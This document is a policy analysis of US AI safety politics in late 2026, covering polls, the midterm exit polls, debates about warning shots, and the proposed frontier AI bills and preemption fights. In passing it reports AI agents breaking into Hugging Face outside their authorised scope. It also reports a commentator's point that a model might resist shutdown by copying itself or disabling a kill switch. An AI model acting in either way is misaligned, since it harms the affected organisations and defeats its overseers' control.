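Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

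Outsiders can't verify these warnings, just as they couldn't verify the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei also signed. Executives also have mixed motives. A leading developer may fear its own models, but it may also want to slow its rivals or look responsible before legislators write the rules.

Amodei's first step could improve the evidence, because evaluators inside the companies could produce findings that others can examine. But the promise was voluntary, so Anthropic and OpenAI could later restrict the evaluators' access.

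### American opinion since 2023

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and changed little over the next two years. In a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent of respondents thought AI could threaten humanity's future.

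In autumn 2026, a survey by AP and the research organisation NORC found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten respondents thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study of voters' attitudes to superintelligence. On election day, AP asked voters whether AI would help or hurt society (Times Leader, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*).

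| Poll and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | Whether AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% thought so |
| Pew, July–August 2023 | 11,201 adults | Concern or excitement about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | The same | 51% more concerned |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | The same | 50% more concerned |
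| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| Study reported by Mousicos, October 2026 | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |
| AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | About 100,000 midterm voters | Whether AI will do more to help or hurt society | About 60% said hurt |

At least half of respondents expressed worry in every poll in the table, whatever the wording. Concern rose sharply around the time people first used ChatGPT, then levelled off. The break-ins may have raised it again, but these polls can't show that because the 2026 questions differ from the earlier ones. The 64 per cent figure might have been the same in June.

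Most of the questions are also broad. People who say that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or human extinction. The questions about human control and superintelligence relate more closely to frontier safety rules, but they measure only whether people agree, not whether they would change their vote over the issue.

Concern about AI's environmental effects increased more clearly. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had grown more worried about them over the previous year.

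Throughout this period, more people worried about AI than named it as a political priority. Inflation, immigration, health care and crime still dominated most general polls of voters' priorities in mid-2026, and AI hardly featured. The share of people who mentioned AI unprompted was small but rising quickly.

### What the November exit polls measured

On 3 November 2026, voters gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. It cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

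Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that data centres were "crucial" to 23 per cent of voters in the NBC poll and a "major" factor for another 33 per cent, or 56 per cent in total. In their account, however, the question was only about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

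If the question covered both AI and data centres, voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer. If it covered only data centres, it did not measure concern about model safety at all.

About a quarter of respondents to the AP poll called AI a "crucial" factor, according to Times Leader, which is very close to NBC's 23 per cent for data centres. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS ran one large voter poll for several news outlets, including AP. The two figures may therefore be the same answers under different labels, so it would be unsafe to treat them as independent confirmation of each other.

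The sample included about 80,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Times Leader's figure of roughly 100,000 probably includes later responses. NPR gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample, so sampling error is a small problem compared with the ambiguity of the question.

Calling an issue crucial is also different from ranking it first. About nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. NBC separately asked which issue was most important. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, a Romanian report on the early results, lists the answers: the economy 39 per cent, democracy 32, immigration 14, health care 8, foreign policy 4 and climate 3. These add up to 100, so voters apparently could not choose AI, and the poll can't show how many would have.

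### Data centres and model safety

An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, offers the best way to separate the two issues. They found that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community, and they asked respondents to explain the opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of the answers, harm to quality of life in 15 per cent, and higher utility bills in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

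Even that 13 per cent probably overstates concern about frontier safety, because distrust of the industry includes dislike of its owners and fear for jobs. The survey also covered all adults three months before the election, so its percentages do not apply directly to voters. Still, it suggests that model safety accounted for only a small part of the opposition to data centres.

The two issues aren't fully separate, since CBS News found that views on data centres were connected to wider views about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented people's fear of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. A building is easier to oppose than a model, and it may attract anger about AI in general. But Steinhauser did not mention losing control of AI, even though his organisation's name suggests an interest in that risk.

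Opposition to data centres affected what politicians did. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, including a ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. The governor of Texas, who in 2025 had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", lost even though he later promised to stop issuing permits.

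The effect of opposition to data centres on votes is less certain. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican. Inflation and President Trump's unpopularity explain so much of the result that it is difficult to isolate the contribution of data centres.

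A legislator can respond to this anger without passing a frontier safety rule. Banning data centre construction, raising data centres' electricity tariffs or ending their tax breaks would satisfy many of these voters, but none of these measures would require developers to test models or report incidents. The election made AI a subject that politicians could win or lose votes on, which was hardly true in 2023. Supporters of a model safety rule still have to persuade legislators that it is part of what voters were asking for.

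### The dispute over waiting for warning shots

Safety advocates had argued for years about whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face would bring rules. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, thought it would not do so unaided. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, says that an event changes someone's mind only if it meets three conditions:

- it provides information that the person already knows would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action;
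- the person can recognise that information quickly;
- it points to an appropriate next step.

Otherwise she expects confusion. In her example, an AI system kills thousands of intensive-care patients, and different hospitals first blame a power cut, a faulty update or sabotage. Investigators find the cause only after the public has lost interest.

The Hugging Face break-in met the second condition better, since OpenAI identified its agents within days. It met the first only for people who already took loss of control seriously, which probably included much of the AI industry and some members of Congress. It did not clearly meet the third, because Amodei wanted embedded evaluators, some legislators wanted mandatory transparency, and Elmore's own group wants a pause. Her account fits the strong reaction among specialists and the weak one among voters. But it would be hard to disprove, because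 almost any disappointing response could be explained by saying that one of the conditions was not met.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives other reasons not to rely on such events. He argues that near-misses seldom make national news, and that people may discover AI's role in an attack or a pandemic only after political attention has moved on. A shock may also draw attention to the wrong issue, such as deepfakes or layoffs, and bring in unions and other groups that have no obligation to today's AI policy specialists. He expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians take positions then and tend to keep them.

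Leicht was too pessimistic about near-misses, at least about how politicians would react to them. The break-ins caused no catastrophe, yet at least nine members of Congress, including a Republican, cited the Hugging Face incident or reports on it in arguing for mandatory transparency. The evidence on late discovery is mixed. OpenAI traced its agents quickly, but Anthropic's earliest case took months to become public. In Britain, the prime minister acted after the attack on the benefits department, before investigators had determined AI's role in it.

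Leicht's warning about the wrong issue fits the November election well. The heads of Climate Power and the League of Conservation Voters were among those who explained the result to reporters, and they talked about affordability and tax breaks for data centres. But this rival issue gained strength gradually, without a shock. Democrats had united around it about a year before the election, as data centres went up and bills rose. Leicht's account of sudden wake-up calls does not cover this kind of gradual change.

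Two less detailed essays are also pessimistic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* asks, among other things, whether an event is likely and would come early enough for people to react. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts that society can still recognize one, partly because its sources of information have degraded. The Hugging Face case is a mild counterexample to the second essay, because the victim, the developer and the reviewers gave compatible accounts of what happened, and people disagreed mainly about what it meant.

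### Political will, felt harm and preparation

In early July 2026, just before the break-in, some safety advocates argued that the main obstacle was a lack of political will. They thought that researchers already knew of many useful precautions that companies were not taking, and that most senior officials had never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. By their count, 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI. They thought more research would change little and called for repeated advocacy by many independent voices.

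Over the next few months, verification improved a great deal but voters' priorities showed no matching change, which supports the view that better evidence does not create pressure by itself. But the fastest changes followed the break-in rather than a campaign. Advocates had asked for outside scrutiny for years, and within about two months of the break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Advocates could plausibly reply that their earlier work had prepared the people who reacted, though this would be easier to judge if someone had recorded which legislators they had briefed beforehand.

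The advocates also complained that officials who heard about dangerous new models thought only of cybersecurity. Britain's response to the break-ins fit this pattern, since ministers put their clause on AI incidents into a cyber bill.

In August, others argued that people must feel a crisis before they accept the burdens of a strict rule. An attack by one AI company's agents on another AI company sounds like the companies' own problem, but an attack that closed an airport or a hospital would not. On this view, data centres cause more anger because people can see them and believe they are paying for them.

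The American polls fit this argument, and so does the British prime minister's change of course after an attack on a department that pays millions of people. The probes of American government websites and the incident at the Australian Medicare portal also involved public bodies, but they did not make model safety a leading issue in the American election. They are weak evidence against the argument, because a probe need not disrupt anyone's day and few Americans had reason to follow events in Australia. The ozone treaty is harder to reconcile with the argument, since governments acted before most people had felt any harm.

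The argument also risks being circular. If the only evidence that people felt a crisis is that they demanded action, the feeling of crisis can't be used to explain the demand. A fairer test would count the people who lost money, time or access to a service, then check whether support for rules rose among them.

Sherman's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* focuses more on what advocates do before a crisis. After the 2008 financial collapse, Congress built its rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Sherman thinks AI safety groups have plenty of proposals, but few people have studied how to communicate them when a crisis arrives. Sherman's suggestions include preparing short texts, defining the problem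 early and building long-term relationships with congressional staff.

Events in autumn 2026 give this some support. Companies were quick to interpret the break-ins in public. Lehane's essay for OpenAI and Amodei's essay appeared within three days of each other in September, and six companies signed a voluntary accord later that month. More than two dozen House members launched a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents rapidly for Congress, as Lau and colleagues reported, but they did not do so until November, and the caucus would have been more useful in July.

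Sherman offers this as a hypothesis to test, and the American examples do not fully support it. Sherman points out that in all of them, the successful proposals came from people with close relationships inside government. An outside group could prepare excellent messages and have nobody in government to deliver them to.

### Verification and concern in autumn 2026

| Factor | United States, autumn 2026 |
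|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Strong on what happened: a victim, developers and outside reviewers confirmed that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Much weaker on the danger of catastrophe, which people inferred from these events, from rising capabilities and from insiders' warnings |
| Public concern | A majority worried, as in 2023, with no clear evidence that the break-ins added to it. AI had become more salient, but mainly through data centres, energy prices and jobs; the salience of model safety was probably low, and the exit polls did not measure it separately |

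## Congress and the White House after the break-ins

Members of Congress had drafted much of a federal frontier AI law before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two House members published a long draft in June 2026, a month before the attack. A bill on shutting models down is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In 2023, senators had only a short list of principles. Congress had passed no binding rule for frontier developers by early December 2026, even though outsiders had confirmed the main break-in, most Americans were worried about AI, and Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress.

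President Trump's opposition to new rules is a large part of why none became law, but Congress never sent him such a bill. The senators who wanted a law could not agree on its text. Much of the wider disagreement in Congress came from an older dispute over whether federal law should stop states from writing their own AI rules.

### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would preempt state laws, meaning that federal law would override them, without putting any federal safety rule in their place. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his colleague Marsha Blackburn tried to save the plan by proposing to cut it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and the use of people's images.

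According to Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Blackburn backed out during the Senate's voting session. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Markup (2025) reported that a handful of Republicans had objected because they feared deepfakes and job losses and wanted to protect states' rights.

The vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by defending the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. That October, Roll Call (2025) reported that he was still interested in one. In December, Everett (2025) wrote in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* that Trump had been unable to get the idea into the annual defence bill because it divided Republicans.

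Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

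Butler's legal point is sound, but the administration could still put pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill resembled California's SB 53 and had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

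In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal AI law, a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would limit the states and require little of companies. How receptive Trump was to a federal AI law therefore depended heavily on what it would do.

### What the House bills would require

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal turned part of their 2023 framework into a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, in autumn 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) names the Act among the bipartisan proposals for oversight.

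The most detailed proposal came from the House. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

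Members of both parties objected to the preemption clause. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption clause.

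On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's announcement, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts them by revenue and spending on AI development. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a report before releasing a new model, and pay for an independent audit every year. Licensed private bodies would also continuously assess the very largest developers.

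An auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed body would assess whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires neither the audit nor the assessment.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the detailed rules. The bill gives this official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and to decide how to license the private assessors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Even if Congress had passed the bill in September, some of its most important duties would have remained largely undefined until the following spring.

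The same summary lists loss of control as an incident that developers must report, without California's condition that someone die or be injured. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, though this depends on how the full text defines loss of control. In June, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had drafted a much narrower reporting bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which gives a developer seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred.

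Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The bill text (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) also lists milder measures, such as switching an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the system, and addresses the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

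Semafor, a news site, pointed out that a capable model might resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. A shutdown order also requires someone to know which system to shut down. The July attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Talks in the Senate, and a ban

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, negotiated a separate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They never published a text, so accounts of its contents come from aides and lobbyists. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were considering a role for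 federal courts when the government wanted to block the release of a dangerous model. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

A duty of care is flexible, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. But a company can't know in advance whether it has done enough, and a hostile or indifferent secretary might never ask for proof. The FRONTIER Act's audits would happen every year whether or not the secretary was interested.

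Anthropic's objections delayed the Senate bill in July, according to a Punchbowl newsletter report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, which would have made it stricter. It also opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and leaving that power out would have made the bill weaker. If the report is right, a single developer could delay an agreement between three senior senators. Anonymous sources may have exaggerated the company's part, since negotiators often find it convenient to blame an outsider.

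Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a framework in July that included a SAFE AI Act. The act would create a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that Warner and two other Democrats also introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

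Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar went much further in September. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Agents had already gotten into secured systems without permission in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say AI is speeding up their research. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban might apply to systems that developers already have.

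| Proposal | Main duties on developers | Power to halt a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Federal testing of advanced models | No release without taking part in the testing | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (Obernolte, Trahan) | Published framework, reports on new models, annual audits, incident reports; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
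| FRONTIER Act, November outline (Trahan) | As in July, with wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties on AI that improves AI | No reported change | Displaces only weaker state laws |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Proof of reasonable precautions on request; testing by government auditors | Under discussion, with a role for federal courts | Blocks state laws on certain AI risks |
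| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Ability to shut systems down | Homeland security secretary may order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Testing and verification led by a federal standards body | None reported | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | No superintelligence; no advanced development until a new agency exists | The ban and the pause themselves | None reported |
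| Anthropic's position in July | Public disclosure of risks | Opposed a continuing injunction power for the Commerce Department | None reported |

Several of the proposals in Congress overlapped considerably. Independent checks and incident reporting appeared in Republican, Democratic and bipartisan plans. The plans differed much more on who could stop a model and what would happen to state law.

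### Three weeks in September

On 9 September OpenAI published Lehane's essay declaring the policy window open. He asked for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including independent assessment and incident reports, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. He also proposed a duty to notify another organisation in writing when a model breaks through its security and gains access to its protected systems or data.

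Lehane wrote that OpenAI would accept an imperfect bill. That promise is useful because companies often support regulation in principle and then object to every draft. But he did not name a federal bill that OpenAI would support, and a company risks little by praising several "serious" proposals when it knows that Congress is unlikely to pass any of them that year.

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers, who were still away from Washington. Her sources called the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill the only one with a chance before 2027 and said that senators might introduce it the following week. By the next morning, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a "rocky road ahead" because the negotiators disagreed on how far to go.

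Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and shares in AI companies fell worldwide the following Monday. That day Trump dismissed the calls for a slower pace and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. He also said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute tech companies, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

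House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House was due to sit for only one more week before the midterms. In July, Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 remaining days that year when both chambers would be in session. Some of those days had passed by late August, when METR and Redwood published their reviews of the attack.

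Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate the next day to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. Under his bill, the companies would control the switch and the government could not use it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the midterms "essentially shut". Kennedy thought a larger AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the "lame duck" session, the few weeks when the old Congress meets after the vote.

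The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee work on the text would have to wait for the lame duck session unless the parties reached an agreement.

The window was open for about three weeks at most, between Lehane's essay and Cruz's remark. Trump's statement on 14 September probably made Republicans less motivated to finish the bill, since they would have been taking a risk for something he seemed unlikely to sign. But even with his support, the negotiators would still have needed to agree on a text. Their disagreements were public three days before he spoke, and a similar agreement had already stalled in July.

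### Did the accord replace a law or prepare one?

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the accord relied mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors and did not rule out later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

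The timing suggests that the accord did not prevent a law, since the Senate talks had already stopped when the executives signed it. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. The White House must have been preparing the accord for some time, and senators who knew about it may have felt less urgency. Still, as in 2023, there was no bill ready to pass that the accord could have displaced.

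The accord could obstruct the next attempt at mandatory rules. Until September, Trump could answer demands for safety rules only by saying that existing powers were enough. Now he can point to auditors at the largest companies and ask Congress to wait for results. Republican senators who do not want to oppose him can use the same excuse.

The opposing case is that auditors hired under the accord will gain experience that legislators could use in writing a statute. The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's SB 315 both require audits. If the six companies let outside auditors in during 2027, legislators will learn what an audit costs and what information auditors need, provided the auditors publish something or report to officials. Congress would learn very little from confidential reports to the companies.

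The 2023 commitments are a discouraging precedent, because three years later the federal government's main response was another set of promises. The accord may still lead to a law, but only if someone in Congress turns it into one. In December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, showed how a critic could use the accord to push for legislation when she argued that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had signed it, could not be trusted without government regulation. But her complaint was about chip sales to China and Huang's personal conduct, and had little to do with model safety.

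### The votes after the midterms

The elections of 3 November removed some veto points but not all. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans, with three unassigned. In the Senate, they count 56 seats for the Democrats and 44 for the Republicans. Bills from the old Congress expire when the new one begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

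| Stage | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | 259 | None; 41 votes to spare |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Constitution requires two thirds of those voting to override a veto, so the override figures assume that every member votes. Ending a filibuster normally takes 60 senators, no matter how many are absent.

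House Democrats can therefore pass a bill alone, even if 40 of their members defect. In the Senate they need four Republicans, which looks achievable because Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy each worked on some kind of AI safety bill in 2026. However, they worked on three different bills and do not yet all support the same text. Kennedy wants a switch that the government can't operate, while Hawley wants federal testing.

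Overriding a veto would take far more Republican votes than passing a bill. Supporters would need 31 House Republicans, about 18 per cent of the party's members there, and 11 Republican senators, exactly a quarter. They would have to vote against their own president on an issue he has called a hoax. Before November, Republicans controlled both chambers and could have blocked a bill before it reached Trump. Now a bill could reach him, and the main obstacle is getting his signature.

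On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill by the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, which would change federal permits for infrastructure and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause. Two thirds of senators can therefore agree on something related to AI, but this was only a vote to proceed, and changes to energy permits have supporters with no interest in AI.

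Another way around a veto is to attach the rule to a bill that the president badly needs. Lawmakers tried this in November with restrictions on chip exports, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the annual defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill on 1 January 2021, so a large enough bill can win two thirds of both chambers. The European Parliament similarly secured its rules on general-purpose models by including them in a law that governments wanted for other reasons. AI safety rules would need a finished text before they could go into such a bill, and the FRONTIER Act was still changing.

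### A floor or a ceiling for the states

The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover exactly the three areas barred to states, so much would depend on how courts interpreted "new".

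On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a floor, so that federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. New York would keep its 72 hours under a federal floor, whereas a ceiling would apply the 15 days everywhere. When a state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, it is harder to tell which law protects people more, and someone would have to decide.

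Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Trahan's revision would also add requirements for companies that use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Preemption is the main thing that Republicans and technology companies would gain from a federal safety law. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members want one national standard. He said at a panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim and that companies needed consistent rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum standard would not provide that consistency, because a company could still face different duties in different states.

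The tech trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that, under the group's own assumptions, nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the cost of safety rules for a few frontier developers, most of which already have to comply with California's law.

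Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. But he also opposed freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get something close to a single standard at the strictest level. The trade group's members would probably resist that almost as strongly as the patchwork of state laws.

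Lehane's essay falls between these positions. Under what he calls "reverse federalism", states would converge on similar safeguards, and Congress would later write them into federal law while leaving room to change them. OpenAI can be patient about preemption as long as the states do converge.

Trahan's switch to a floor may have made the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact. House Democrats don't need Obernolte's vote, and many of them will find a floor much easier to support. In the Senate, the four Republicans may want a ceiling in return for accepting audits. Trump has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws, so he has even less reason to sign a bill that protects them.

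### Which committee would write the law

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. By September neither had moved it forward, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Other AI bills concern homeland security or the courts, and any committee that shares responsibility for a bill can delay or rewrite it.

A select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject, could bring this work together. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to elect Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea in November to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought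 of the plan.

The incoming leaders have an interest in keeping their power, but they also have a practical argument against a new select committee. Select committees often lack the authority to send bills to the floor, so the standing committees might have to repeat the work. A new committee would also need staff and members just when attention to AI is highest. Schumer's 2023 forums used up months in a similar way.

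The next Congress will include members with experience drafting AI safety rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November. He wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that would require developers to promptly report a loss of control over agents.

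On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on preemption, a new Senate committee, or which ideas should go into a law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could align their proposals with the March framework in which the White House asked Congress to protect children and restrain electricity costs, among other things. This might win Trump's signature, but none of the goals AP lists from that framework concerns dangerous models. Democrats would have to offer support for the president's priorities in exchange for a safety chapter that he does not want.

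Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful than she had been a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states kept passing laws. Sanders said that week that AI development was a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt frontier development. Such demands may help supporters of audits, since a moderate bill looks safer beside a ban, but those supporters may also lose votes if people who want a halt refuse anything less.

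### The four factors in September and December 2026

| Factor | Mid-September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Strong on the break-ins; much weaker on the danger of catastrophe | Little changed |
| Public concern | A majority worried, but with no clear sign that model safety was a priority for voters | Still widespread, and AI more prominent after the elections, mainly because of data centres |
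| Available solution | Complete bills in the House, but no agreed text in the Senate and no settlement on state laws | More detailed ideas, but a leading bill under revision, its Republican co-author undecided, and preemption still in dispute |
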